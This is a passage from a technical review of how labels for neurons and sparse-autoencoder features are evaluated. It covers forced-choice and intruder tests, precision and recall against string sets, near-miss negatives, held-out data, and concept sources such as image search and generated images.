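| ResNet-50, extreme images | 83% | 60.0% | 23 points |
| ViT-B/32, extreme images | 80% | 53.6% | about 26 points |

ResNet-50 looks more interpretable than ViT-B/32 on raw accuracy, but subtracting the baselines reverses the order. Forced-choice results need a measured baseline because 50% is only the score expected from blind guessing.

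### Neurons compared with learned features

Colin and colleagues used the forced-choice test to find out whether learned features are more coherent than neurons. They recruited 481 people and tested 80 neurons in each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each neuron, they took its top 300 images and used non-negative matrix factorisation to split the layer's activity on those images into ten directions. Like a sparse autoencoder, this method is meant to separate patterns that share neurons. They then tested the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten. Each participant saw either only neurons or only learned directions.

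To prevent people from guessing by category, a control experiment used low-activation references from the same categories as the high-activation ones, or from the nearest broader category. People were then right on 85.1% of trials for learned directions in ResNet50 and 76.2% for neurons. In VGG16, the figures were 81.5% and 77.1%. The gap in ResNet50 was smaller without the control (83.5% against 78.8%), so guessing by category does not seem to explain the advantage of learned directions. Learned directions were also easier in deeper layers, but depth made no significant difference for neurons.

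This is good evidence that the learned directions were more coherent than the neurons, though the neurons showed some coherence too. After looking through the trials by hand, the authors concluded that their control had worked only partly. Each direction also came from the top images of a single neuron, so the result may not apply to features learned from a whole layer.

People found ResNet50 more interpretable than VGG16 when they saw learned directions, but not when they saw neurons. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because ResNet50 spreads its patterns over more neurons.

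### Finding the intruder

For text, Paulo and Belrose used an intruder test. The judge sees five short excerpts and has to pick the intruder, the one that doesn't activate the feature but does activate others. The other four activate the feature at a similar strength, because they come from the same decile (tenth) of its activation distribution. Highlights mark the activating tokens in those four and random tokens in the intruder, so that its formatting doesn't give it away. A judge guessing at random would be right 20% of the time.

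The authors served as the human judges for 105 sparse-autoencoder features from SmolLM2, a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% in the highest deciles. A third of the features scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%. The judges saw only 10 to 20 sets of excerpts for a typical feature. With 15 sets, a score near 64% has a standard error of about 12 points, so these results are more reliable for the whole group than for any one feature.

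Language models can do the judging on a larger scale. Claude Sonnet 3.5's feature scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, while two human judges correlated at 0.87 on a smaller set of 40 features. A weak model is a much less useful judge. Llama 3.1 8B found only 27% of intruders, and its scores correlated with the human ones at 0.52. People mostly rated features as more coherent than Claude did, which suggests that Claude was not relying on obscure patterns that people can't see.

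The human results also show that label scores can differ from coherence. One label score, in which a language model is given the label and predicts which excerpts activate the feature, correlated at only 0.48 with human intruder accuracy. Another, in which the model judges whether the highlighted tokens are the activating ones, correlated at 0.77.

Accuracy was up to 20 points lower in the weakest decile than in the strongest but still well above chance, so in this case at least, coherence extended beyond the top examples. For the most coherent features, accuracy stayed above 75% in every decile.

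But each decile could be coherent while having a different meaning from the others. Paulo and Belrose checked this by drawing four excerpts from one decile and the intruder from another, so that all five activated the feature. If a feature switched on for only one meaning, its deciles would look alike and accuracy would be the 20% expected by chance. When four excerpts came from the top decile and the intruder from the bottom one, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time. With four weak excerpts and a strong intruder, accuracy fell to about 13%, presumably because the strong excerpt was the clearest example of the theme and one of the weak ones looked stranger. They conclude that most of the features are not both on-off and monosemantic. Some could still represent one meaning to varying degrees, although Paulo and Belrose did not expect accuracy for such features to differ so much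 between the two directions.

### Replacing the judge with distances

The intruder test needs a capable language model for every trial. Paulo and Belrose also tried a cheaper test that uses an embedding model, which turns each excerpt into a vector so that similar texts lie close together. It starts from N activating examples e₊ and N non-activating examples e₋, and adds one new excerpt of each kind, q₊ and q₋. For each new excerpt, it measures how much closer the excerpt lies to its own group than to the other:

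Δ₊ = (1/N) [Σ cos(q₊, e₊) − Σ cos(q₊, e₋)]

Δ₋ = (1/N) [Σ cos(q₋, e₋) − Σ cos(q₋, e₊)]

Here cos is cosine similarity. Repeating this with different excerpts gives an AUROC, which measures how well a score separates two groups (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). As with the intruder test, the highest deciles were the easiest to tell apart from non-activating text. Different deciles of the same feature were hard to separate, with an AUROC of at most about 0.7.

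Extra training raised the embedding scores' correlation with human intruder accuracy from 0.42 to 0.78, about the same as that of the language-model scores in the same comparison (0.75). Paulo and Belrose trained the embedding model on about 300 features, taken from another network, that had already scored well on two label-based tests. Because these features are easy to label, the trained model may give low scores to coherent features that are hard to put into words. It is a reasonable way to screen many features, but a low score is worth rechecking with a person or a stronger model.

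### Units that respond to several things

A polysemantic unit can pass all these tests. For example, a unit might respond strongly to dogs and half as strongly to violins. Its top images all show dogs, so people will do well on the forced-choice test. In an intruder test, the images in the upper deciles will consistently show dogs and those in the lower ones violins, so the average score will be high. Even if dogs and violins were evenly mixed among the top images, a participant in a forced-choice trial would only have to match the new image to half of the references.

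One remedy is to group the activating inputs before looking for a theme, as Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) do for language models in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. PRISM takes 1,000 excerpts spread across the top 1% of a unit's activations, turns them into vectors and sorts them into five clusters. A language model then labels each cluster from its 20 strongest excerpts. The polysemanticity score is the average cosine similarity between the five labels, so a low score means the unit responds to several different things.

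In a GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI's earlier work had marked as "possibly monosemantic", PRISM found clusters that included quantities and time periods, personal experiences and opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns. Across the GPT-2 XL neurons tested, the best of PRISM's five labels was also much better than the earlier single label at picking out texts that activate the neuron (an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.64). Part of that lead comes from having five attempts, because the best of five labels taken from other neurons still reached 0.65.

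PRISM has some weaknesses as a test of coherence. It always makes five clusters, so even a unit with one meaning gets five labels, and the score relies on the language model wording them similarly. The clusters also depend on whole excerpts of up to 512 tokens, so a neuron that responds only to the word "a" could get five clusters on five topics. In the only human check, one co-author labelled the clusters of just six units without seeing PRISM's labels, though the resulting ratings correlated highly with the automatic score. Because PRISM uses only the top 1%, it would also miss the violins if they all lay below that.

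Dreyer and colleagues work without written labels, using the vectors of a unit's example images. They compute one measure of how clear the examples' common theme is and another of whether the examples contain several distinct meanings. They compared these measures with human perception in user studies. These measures, too, can detect only meanings that appear among the chosen examples.

A label can also score well while missing one of a feature's meanings. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe a hypothetical feature that activates on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random test sample will probably contain neither, so the label "Socrates" gets a perfect score for predicting that the feature never activates in the sample.

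Zhang and Wang's own test has a language model read a feature's label and rank three examples by activation, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the range. A random order is right one time in six. They evaluated more than 600 sparse autoencoders and grouped features by dominance, the average share of the total activation that a feature contributes. The model got 61.8% of rankings right for the most dominant quarter of features, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small but appeared in 65% of the autoencoders, and it matters because dominant features make up much of any explanation that uses the autoencoder.

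Since this test uses a written label, dominant features could score lower because they are harder to describe, not because they mix more concepts. Zhang and Wang have better evidence from 210 autoencoders trained on synthetic data, where they knew the true concepts and needed no labels. Dominant features in these autoencoders were also less likely to stay within one concept.

### Coherent units with wrong labels

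A unit can pass a coherence test even if its label is wrong. The dog unit from the earlier table, which is active on only 10% of dog pictures, would do very well on an intruder test. Its active images all contain dogs, and an intruder drawn at random from the inactive images would contain no dog 91% of the time. A judge who looked for the picture without a dog, and guessed when there wasn't one, would be right about 93% of the time. The judge would never find out that the unit is inactive on most dog pictures, because the test rarely includes those pictures.

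People can also be confident about a theme and still get it wrong. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, participants studied the top images of sparse-autoencoder features from six image models. Some then clicked on the part of a new image where they thought the feature was active, and others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. Average confidence was highest for features from DINOv2, at 3.68 out of 5. But DINOv2 had the lowest click score (71, where chance is 50 and the best model reached 86), and people agreed least about what its features represented. The paper also gives examples of features that people described confidently but inaccurately, judged by how well an image-text model matched the description to the feature's top images.

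The curve detector 3b:379, with its many clock images, could have misled people in the same way. A judge would easily pick out a picture without a clock and would probably call the unit a clock detector.

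## Stating a label so that it can fail

To catch a wrong label such as "clock", a researcher has to turn it into a prediction about particular inputs. If neuron 3b:379 responds to clocks, it should activate on a clock made only of straight lines and stay inactive on a drawn curve with no clock. *Curve Detectors* reports that the neuron responded strongly to drawn curves, so the second prediction was false.

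*SAGE* (2025), a method that uses a language-model agent to label sparse-autoencoder features, similarly defines a label as a description of the set of input patterns that activate a feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of labels with poor precision, where the feature stayed inactive on texts that the label covered. Neuronpedia, a public database of features, described one feature as web development instructions, but texts written from that description did not activate it. The feature responded to material about Dart, a programming language. Another feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs", but its actual trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. Because "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, the label would have seemed correct when compared with the top examples. *SAEExplainer* chose both cases to show the advantages of its own method, so they don't indicate how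 common such mistakes are.

### What to decide before looking at the results

If a researcher makes the choices below after seeing the activations, they can usually find a version of the test that the label passes. The right-hand column shows what they might write down in advance for the dog unit.

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| The unit | One channel in a named layer of a named network, averaged over the image |
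| The activation cutoff or range | "Active" means an activation in the top 10% |
| The population of inputs | Photographs from a named dataset, excluding those used to write the label |
| The pass mark | Precision and recall both at least 0.7 |
| How to draw units | 100 channels at random from the layer, with every result reported |

The cutoff needs care because it alone can determine the result. With the earlier cutoff at the top 1%, the dog unit's precision could not have exceeded 0.1, even if it had been a perfect dog detector, because there were ten times as many dog images as images that could count as active. With a cutoff at the top 10%, a perfect dog detector would score 1 on both measures, and a spaniel detector would still fail. A label can also apply to only part of a unit's range. "Snow scenes" is a reasonable label for the top of neuron 136's range, provided the researcher states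 that limit and tests the label there.

The population matters because a label can be right for one collection and wrong for another, as with BERT's neuron 221. The pass mark should depend on what the label is for. Using a unit to find watermarked images requires high precision, or the unit will miss most of them. Recall matters more if the plan is to delete the unit, because deleting it also affects every other kind of input that activates it.

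How researchers choose units can greatly change the result. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the same label test on two groups of 100 features from each of eight language models. One group was chosen at random, and the other contained the features whose removal most damaged the model's predictions. In GPT-2, labels for the random features had an average AUROC of 0.75, while labels for the most important features averaged 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. When the two language models that wrote and tested the labels swapped roles, the averages were 0.71 and 0.67. In Llama-3.1-8B there was almost no gap even before the swap. Reporting only one group could therefore mislead readers about the other.

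Filters also affect which units a result covers. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a language model uses a feature's label to predict which of two images activates the feature more. The researchers first removed features that were active almost everywhere or almost never, and those that responded more to backgrounds. They then drew 1,000 at random from the remaining features for which they could form five suitable image pairs. The procedure is sensible, but the result applies only to features that pass the filters, so a reader also needs to know how many failed.

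### A test with two sets of strings

Huang and colleagues' reading of a label, that the neuron activates on all and only the inputs that fit it, becomes testable once the label stands for a set of strings. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" stands for "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", but also for "the year before 2002" and endless other phrases. Huang and colleagues therefore approximate the set with a finite list. If S(E) is the set for label E and a(q) is the neuron's activation on string q, the label predicts that, for every q in the test data,

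a(q) > 0 if and only if q is in S(E).

The test data must include strings outside the set, such as "pizza" or "$5.75". Otherwise they can't show that the neuron also responds to other things.

Huang and colleagues applied this test to neurons in GPT-2 XL. They started with the roughly 1,700 neurons whose GPT-4 labels had scored at least 0.8 in the work of Bills and colleagues, and drew 300 of them at random. For each neuron they built two test sets:

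1. **Strings that the label covers.** GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and wrote a sentence around each. The share that activated the neuron is the label's precision.
2. **Strings that activate the neuron.** The researchers searched a large body of text for these, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fitted the label. The share that fitted is the label's recall.

They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones. Most mistakes involved labels about spelling, because GPT-3.5 doesn't receive words as individual letters. For those labels, they used a short program to decide which strings fitted.

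Average precision was 0.64, meaning that the typical neuron was inactive on about a third of the strings its label covered. Average recall was 0.50, meaning that half of the strings that activated the neuron didn't fit the label. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56. These were some of the best-scoring labels among more than 300,000, so the result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on the labels.

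The F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the GPT-4 score, so among these neurons a higher GPT-4 score did not indicate a more accurate label. (The GPT-4 score uses a small sample of text that seldom contains the strings on which a label fails.) But all 300 neurons had GPT-4 scores between 0.8 and 1, and correlations are usually weaker over such a narrow range, so the GPT-4 score might still separate good labels from terrible ones.

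Most of the errors don't seem to come from Huang and colleagues' choice to count any activation above zero. When they fitted a simple classifier to each neuron's activation, which in effect moves the cutoff, the average F1 rose only to 0.60. The test could still be too strict, since Bills and colleagues described a score above 0.8 as meaning that the label accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour.

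The test is less reliable for a single label than for the average. With 20 strings, a precision of 0.64 has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The test also counts rare and common strings equally, so this precision can differ from the share of occurrences in ordinary text that activate the neuron.

The individual errors are informative too:

- A neuron labelled as responding to names, specifically those of mathematicians, scientists and artists, activated on "Einstein" but not on "Stephen Hawking". It also activated in a sentence about a software engineer.
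- A neuron labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" responded about as strongly when the researchers replaced each adjective with its opposite, for example "major turning point" for "minor turning point". The neuron may respond to the size of a change, whether large or small.
- The "days of the week" neuron also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on". The days it missed were ones without "on" before them.

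Huang and colleagues looked through 100 labels with recall errors and found at least six that involved opposites. In most of the other cases, the neuron activated on a coherent concept unrelated to the label, as a polysemantic neuron would. Labels about the form of a word had higher precision than the rest (0.78 against 0.62), perhaps because it is clearer which strings they cover.

### Vague labels and inclusion rules

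Before testing a label, someone has to decide which inputs it covers, and the wording often leaves this unclear. One of GPT-4's labels was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If the neuron activates on a question mark, the first half of the label fits, and if it doesn't, the second half fits, so neither result counts against the label. Huang and colleagues also give the examples "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" and "mentions of pizza and related food items". The pizza label might cover all Italian food, the ingredients of a pizza, or both. More than 30% of the labels in the dataset contain the phrase "related to".

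Huang and colleagues think this is a problem with natural language itself. People can ask a speaker to clarify an unclear remark, but they can't do that with a label that a program wrote months ago. Researchers could restrict labels to a less ambiguous subset of English, but readers would then need training to interpret it. Huang and colleagues suggest that an existing formal language may be better, such as a programming language, whose rules already define what an expression means.

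A simpler solution is to keep the English label and add inclusion rules. For the punctuation neuron, the rules might be that a full stop at the end of a sentence counts, while question marks, exclamation marks and the points in "3.14" or "e.g." do not. Any of these cases can now show that the label is wrong. Huang and colleagues do this themselves on a small scale when they specify that "between 2000 and 2003" includes both end years. Researchers can also reject some labels before testing. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instructs a language model to be wary of labels such as "things", "terms" or "important words", and to accept a comma-separated list only if its items describe a single property.

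*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small formal language for labels with three basic elements, which match an exact string, any form of a word, or any member of a category. A label can combine these in sequence or limit them to a context. For example, a feature that responds to times such as "7 p.m." gets a label that means "a time, followed by the exact string 'p.m.'".

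For features from GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, these labels were about as accurate as ordinary English ones, and more consistent. When Boggust and colleagues labelled the same feature repeatedly from different samples of its examples, they got an identical label 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for two methods that produce English labels.

They also asked 24 AI experts to read a label and write three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. This is a good test of whether a label lets a person make predictions. On 9 of 12 features, the experts did at least as well with the formal labels as with the English ones. One expert took an English label about hours "in the 'p.m.' format" to mean any time in the evening, and so left out the "p.m." that the feature needed. The experts needed only a short description and one example to use the formal language,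 which suggests that Huang and colleagues overestimated the need for training. People outside AI might find it harder.

Even the formal labels were sometimes imprecise. One feature labeled with the category "musician" responded to the names of famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but the label wrongly implies that it would also respond strongly to "guitarist". The language also doesn't specify whether the exact string "fruit" matches "Fruit". A formal language seems to reduce the number of inclusion rules a researcher has to write, but some are still necessary.

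### Near-miss negatives

A test also needs *negatives*, inputs on which the label predicts no activation or on which the unit is inactive. Researchers often draw these at random, which makes the test easy because a random picture is usually unrelated to both the label and the unit. A near-miss negative resembles the positive examples but lacks the one feature that should matter.

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature whose top images nearly all showed spiders on webs. Other labelling methods called it "spider" or "garden spider", but one of the top images showed a web with no spider. The paper's method takes each top image and finds the most similar image on which the feature's activation is below its average. Here, those images showed spiders and insects without webs. After the method removed what the two sets of images had in common,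 the best label was "spider web". The paper also gives the example of a neuron that responds to cartons but could be labelled "cat", because cats often sit in cartons.

Random negatives would have done little to reveal the mistake. Suppose that 80% of the images that activate a web unit contain a spider, and that 1% of random images do. The label "spider" then classifies 80% of the active images and 99% of the random ones correctly, for an average accuracy of about 90%. If the negatives are instead pictures of spiders without webs, the label misclassifies them all and the average falls to 40%.

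Near misses can also be too close. For a feature that responds to elephants, the method found other animals in the same habitat, removed what they shared with the elephants, and produced "elephant tree", a kind of plant. The corresponding mistake in a test would be to include a negative that fits the label, so someone has to check the near misses against the inclusion rules.

Bouanani and colleagues also used near misses to check candidate labels. They used a model that compares images with text, and found that labels written with the help of near misses matched the top images 1.0% better than labels written without them, and matched the near misses 0.6% less well. But this check doesn't measure what the unit does. They also tested how well a unit's activation separates generated images of the labelled concept from 500 random photographs. This is a weak check on the fine distinctions that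 their method should improve, because random photographs are rarely close to the labelled concept.

Their near misses are also all images that leave the unit inactive, so they can show that a label is too broad but not that it is too narrow. To find out whether a unit responds to more than its label covers, a researcher should choose near misses by their meaning, without looking at the activations, and then measure how the unit responds to them. Huang and colleagues did this when they changed "minor" to "major".

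Delisle and Tan's experiment shows how much the choice of negatives can matter for language models. They tested each feature's label against random excerpts where the feature was inactive, and then against harder ones where it was inactive but a feature with a similar direction was active. For randomly drawn features, the average AUROC was lower with the harder negatives in all eight models, falling from 0.832 to 0.708 in Gemma-2-2B, for example, and from 0.753 to 0.677 in GPT-2. The labels were still better than chance, but part of their apparent accuracy came from recognising the general topic. This fits an earlier finding in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) that labels tend to be too broad and that similar sentences are better at refuting them.

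Near misses matter most for ambitious labels. Several research teams had compared step-by-step reasoning with ordinary text and called the features whose activations differed most "reasoning features". In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote that such a feature should activate on reasoning, stay inactive on other text that merely contains phrases such as "therefore", and keep activating when the reasoning is reworded.

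They took the 100 features that differed most in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted each feature's most activating words into ordinary text. This raised the activation of 45 to 90% of the features, depending on the combination and counting small effects. In the 14 combinations of the main experiment, 23 to 66% of features showed a large effect.

A language model then searched for counterexamples for 248 of the features that had not responded to the inserted words. It wrote text without reasoning in a similar style, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine, and paraphrased passages of reasoning that had activated the feature. Ma and colleagues counted text without reasoning as a counterexample if it produced more than half of the feature's maximum activation on the original passages, and a paraphrase if it produced less than 5% of that maximum. None of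 the 248 features passed.

This is strong evidence against calling these features "reasoning features" in the strict sense. It doesn't measure the error rate on ordinary text, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and such a search would probably find exceptions to many useful labels. The network could also represent reasoning across many features at once, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

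### Held-out inputs

Even good near misses won't reveal that a label is too specific to the examples used to write it. If those examples are five images of a brown dog on wet grass, then "brown dog on wet grass" fits all five, and it correctly excludes random images, cats on grass and brown horses. The researcher discovers the mistake only by looking at new images that activate the unit and finding black dogs on sofas. These images have to be held out, meaning that nobody used them to write or choose the label.

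Delisle and Tan wrote labels from one set of articles and tested them on another, with about 500,000 tokens in each. Splitting by article is better than splitting by sentence, because sentences from the same article share names and topics, and a label based on one of those names could still pass. They also drew the activating test examples from all four quarters of the feature's range of nonzero activations, not just the top quarter.

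Data is held out only if nobody has used it to improve the label. *SAGE* tests several candidate labels for a feature and refines them over multiple rounds. This is a good way to find a label, but the inputs that led to revisions helped shape it, so the final version needs to be tested on new inputs.

Testing a label on held-out inputs from the same collection can't show whether the label holds only for that collection. If the label is supposed to apply to English in general, some of the test data has to come from other sources.

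### Searching from text to units

Some tools, such as SemanticLens, let a researcher search for neurons with a text query, which then serves as the label. *ESSI* (2026) proposes a way to do semantic search over sparse-autoencoder features in a vision model with less compute. The same rules apply to these searches, but the researcher also has to choose all the queries before running any of them and check that the test data contains examples of each concept.

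The result should then include every query on the list, with queries that return no good unit counted as failures. If a researcher runs 40 queries and 14 return a unit that passes the test, the success rate is 35%, even if a figure showing only the best five would look impressive. In the SemanticLens study, "Angus" and "Hereford" would be failures, and leaving them out would overstate how many of the concepts the network represents. "Person" would probably fail too, since the units it returned had narrower themes. If the researcher changed the query to "hijab" after seeing the images, the new label might be good, but the researcher would have to test it on new images.

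Held-out data is especially important here because a search picks the best match from many units. Suppose an unrelated unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the test by luck, and the search covers a layer of 2,048 channels. If the channels are independent, the probability that at least one passes by luck is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁴⁸, or about 87%. On fresh images, a unit that had passed by luck would again have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing.

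## Finding out which inputs contain the concept

To score the label "dog", a researcher needs to know how strongly each test input activates the unit and whether it contains a dog. The network computes the activation, but the researcher needs another source for the input's *concept label*, which is usually 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the choice of this source as separate from the choice of score. Any mistakes in the concept labels carry over into the score.

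For text, the usual source is a language model. For images, there are five common sources:

| Source | Cost | Concepts covered | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated dataset | Free if it exists | Only those on the annotators' list | Objects that nobody marked |
| Image search | Low | Most things that have a common name | Results that don't show the concept, and "other" images that do |
| Generated images | Computing time for every label | Whatever the generator can draw | Unrealistic images, and no concept labels for real ones |
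| Vision-language model | Minutes of computing for a whole dataset | Almost any text | Concepts that the model recognises poorly |
| Paid raters | About $0.004 per judgment | Whatever a non-expert can recognise | Roughly one judgment in four or five |

### Annotated datasets

Broden, which Network Dissection uses, and ADE20K are both annotated datasets. ADE20K has more than 27,000 images of 365 kinds of scene, with outlines around objects and their parts. Both datasets are convenient for testing a neuron's label, but only if the label names something the annotators marked.

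Missing annotations also make good labels look bad. If annotators marked the dog in only 60% of dog pictures, a unit that activated on every dog picture and nothing else would get a recall of 0.6, because 40% of its active images would seem to have no dog. ImageNet has this problem because it gives each photograph a single class, so a picture filed under "tennis ball" may well contain an unmarked dog.

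In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) found ADE20K's annotations too incomplete for testing their neuron labels, so they paid online workers to fill the gaps in 1,050 images. Five workers looked at each image and ticked which of 33 concepts applied, each earning $5 per batch of 30 images. The total was $875 before fees, which is cheap, but it covered only 33 concepts.

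### Image search and the crosswalk neuron

A researcher can also type a unit's label into an image search engine and treat the results as images of the concept. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues did this in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) for the 64 neurons in a late layer of a network that recognises ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms and streets.

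Their labels came from concept induction, a method based on formal logic. For each neuron, a program took the ADE20K images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20%. It then searched about two million concepts derived from Wikipedia for the one that best separated the two groups. Neuron 1 got the label "cross walk", which classified 99.4% of the images correctly.

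That figure is less impressive given that every active neuron's label scored above 96%. Image search is good at exposing bad labels that score well. The label "plank, casserole" scored 99.8%, but when Dalal and colleagues tested it on new images from a search for those words, only 3.75% of those images activated the neuron.

For neuron 1, the search for "cross walk" returned 233 usable images. Of the 186 used in the first test, 165 (88.7%) activated the neuron. So did 28.9% of the images found by searching for the other neurons' labels. Dalal and colleagues confirm a label if at least 80% of its own images activate the neuron, regardless of how many of the other images do, so "cross walk" passed.

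The 2023 paper gives the threshold for activation as 80% of the neuron's maximum, which for neuron 1 is 8.72. That can't be right, because in a second test on the remaining 47 crosswalk images, 91% supposedly reached the threshold, yet their median activation was only 4.13. *Error-margin Analysis* gives almost the same percentages for neuron 1 (88.8% and 28.2%) and lists them as activation above zero. The threshold was therefore almost certainly zero, so an image counted as active however weakly it activated the neuron.

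In the terms used here, 88.7% is the label's precision, the share of crosswalk images that activate the neuron. It doesn't tell us how many of the neuron's active images show a crosswalk, which also depends on how common crosswalks are. Suppose that 1% of a collection of 10,000 images show one:

| | Crosswalk | No crosswalk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 89 | 2,863 | 2,952 |
| Neuron inactive | 11 | 7,037 | 7,048 |
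| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 89 of the 2,952 images that activate neuron 1, or about 3%, would show a crosswalk, so someone who read "neuron 1 is active" as "there is a crosswalk" would be wrong 97% of the time.

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more crosswalks. *Error-margin Analysis* reports that only 1.5% of the other images exceeded 40% of the neuron's maximum. The median crosswalk image reached just 38%, so this threshold would also exclude more than half of the crosswalk images. In the same collection, at most about a quarter of the images above the threshold would show a crosswalk.

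*Error-margin Analysis* confuses these two quantities. It reports that 12.4% of images without a buffet activated neuron 62 above 20% of its maximum, and concludes that taking such an activation as a sign of a buffet would be wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. But if 1% of images showed a buffet, at least 92% of these activations would come from images without one, even if every image with a buffet activated the neuron this strongly.

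### How reliable the search results are

A search engine also mislabels some images. Most of the crosswalk images that Dalal and colleagues show as failing to activate neuron 1 were computer graphics rather than photographs, and one showed mostly sky. These failures may be due more to the search results than to the neuron.

Mistakes among the "other" images are harder to notice, because nobody checked whether those images contained the concept. Neuron 0, labelled "building", was active on 89% of the images for its label and 72% of the others. This small gap may understate how well the label fits, because the others included images found by searching for "skyscraper", which presumably showed buildings. For a related label, "building and dome", the share of non-matching images that activated neuron 0 fell from 78% to 26% when the workers' annotations of ADE20K replaced image search.

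For crosswalks, the change of images had the opposite effect at higher thresholds. The share of non-matching images that activated neuron 1 above 20% of its maximum rose from 6.8% with image search to 16.4% with ADE20K. One possible reason is that more of the ADE20K images show roads, which Dalal and colleagues suspect also activate this neuron. An error rate measured on one set of non-matching images may not hold for another.

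### Counting confirmed labels

*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) used the same image-search test to compare concept induction with CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4. GPT-4 received lists of the objects in the images that did and did not activate a neuron, and named what distinguished the two groups. For labels that reached the 80% mark, a statistical test on the remaining images then checked whether the images for a label tended to activate the neuron more than the others did.

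| Method | Neurons at the 80% mark | Distinct labels | Neurons after the statistical test | Distinct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 | 25 | 12 |

The last 19 should probably be 18. The 20 labels from concept induction include "skyscraper" twice, and "building" failed the statistical test.

The paper counts distinct labels and concludes that concept induction did best. If we count neurons instead, GPT-4 comes first, with 25 of the 64 against 19. The number of distinct labels is a reasonable measure of how varied a method's vocabulary is, but to find out how many neurons have a usable label, we should count neurons.

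Both tests are also fairly easy to pass. Neuron 43, labelled "central reservation", passed even though it was active on 85% of the other images, because it was more strongly active on the images for its label.

Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler (2025), in *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*, repeated the procedure with an automated pipeline. They retrained the network on the original ten scenes and confirmed labels for 15 neurons, compared with 19 before. On four other sets of scenes they confirmed 17, 15, 19 and 7. The lowest number was for the largest set, which had 50 kinds of scene. The method works on more than one network, but each time it leaves most of the 64 neurons without a confirmed label. There are also fewer different labels than confirmed neurons, since ten of the 17 confirmed neurons in the second set have the same label, "mountain".

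Neuron 22 was labeled "skyscraper" in the original network and "bus and autobus" after retraining. Akkamahadevi and colleagues attribute the change to randomness in training and to the method's sensitivity to small differences in activation. Training starts from random weights, so the neuron at position 22 need not learn the same thing each time. Each label therefore applies to only one trained network, and the change isn't evidence that either label was wrong.

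Researchers still use this test. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) keeps the 80% threshold and uses up to 100 search results per label. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026), a neuron with the confirmed label "bathtub" was active on all of the images for that label and on 52% of the other images.

### Generated images

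Instead of searching for images of a concept, a researcher can have a text-to-image model draw them. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, turned this into a general test of neuron labels:

1. A text-to-image model generates a set of images, typically 50, from the label.
2. The network processes these images and a control set of ordinary photographs, usually the validation images for its training dataset.
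3. A score compares the neuron's activations on the two sets.

CoSy uses two scores. One is the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random generated image activates the neuron more than a random control image does. The other, the mean activation difference, measures how far apart the two averages are:

MAD = (mean on generated images − mean on control images) / (standard deviation on control images)

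Kopf and colleagues first checked the test on neurons whose correct labels they knew. They used 50 output neurons from each of four image classifiers, where each neuron's correct label is the name of its class. The correct labels had an average AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen labels had 0.44 to 0.49, about what guessing would give. Generated images activated these neurons slightly more than real photographs of the same class, but the two ranges of activation overlapped heavily.

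This is a good check, but an easy one. A random class is usually very different from the correct one, so the result doesn't show that CoSy can tell "spider" from "spider web". Switching from real to generated images may also change the responses of output neurons less than those of neurons in the middle of a network. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* reports hidden neurons whose average activation dropped on images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

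Kopf and colleagues then tested three labelling methods on 50 random neurons from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. CLIP-Dissect's labels had average AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.95. INVERT, which picks the dataset label that the neuron separates best from everything else, scored between 0.73 and 0.96, but it may have had an advantage because it chooses labels by their AUROC. MILAN scored between 0.44 and 0.65, not far from chance. In a separate test of one network, every method generally scored lower in earlier layers.

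Some of MILAN's labels, such as "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", are hard for an image generator to draw. A low score could mean either that the label is wrong or that the generated images don't show the concept. Kopf and colleagues reply that a good label should be understandable anyway. That is fair for "nothing" but less so for "white areas", which may accurately describe a neuron in an early layer.

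### Searching for labels with a generator

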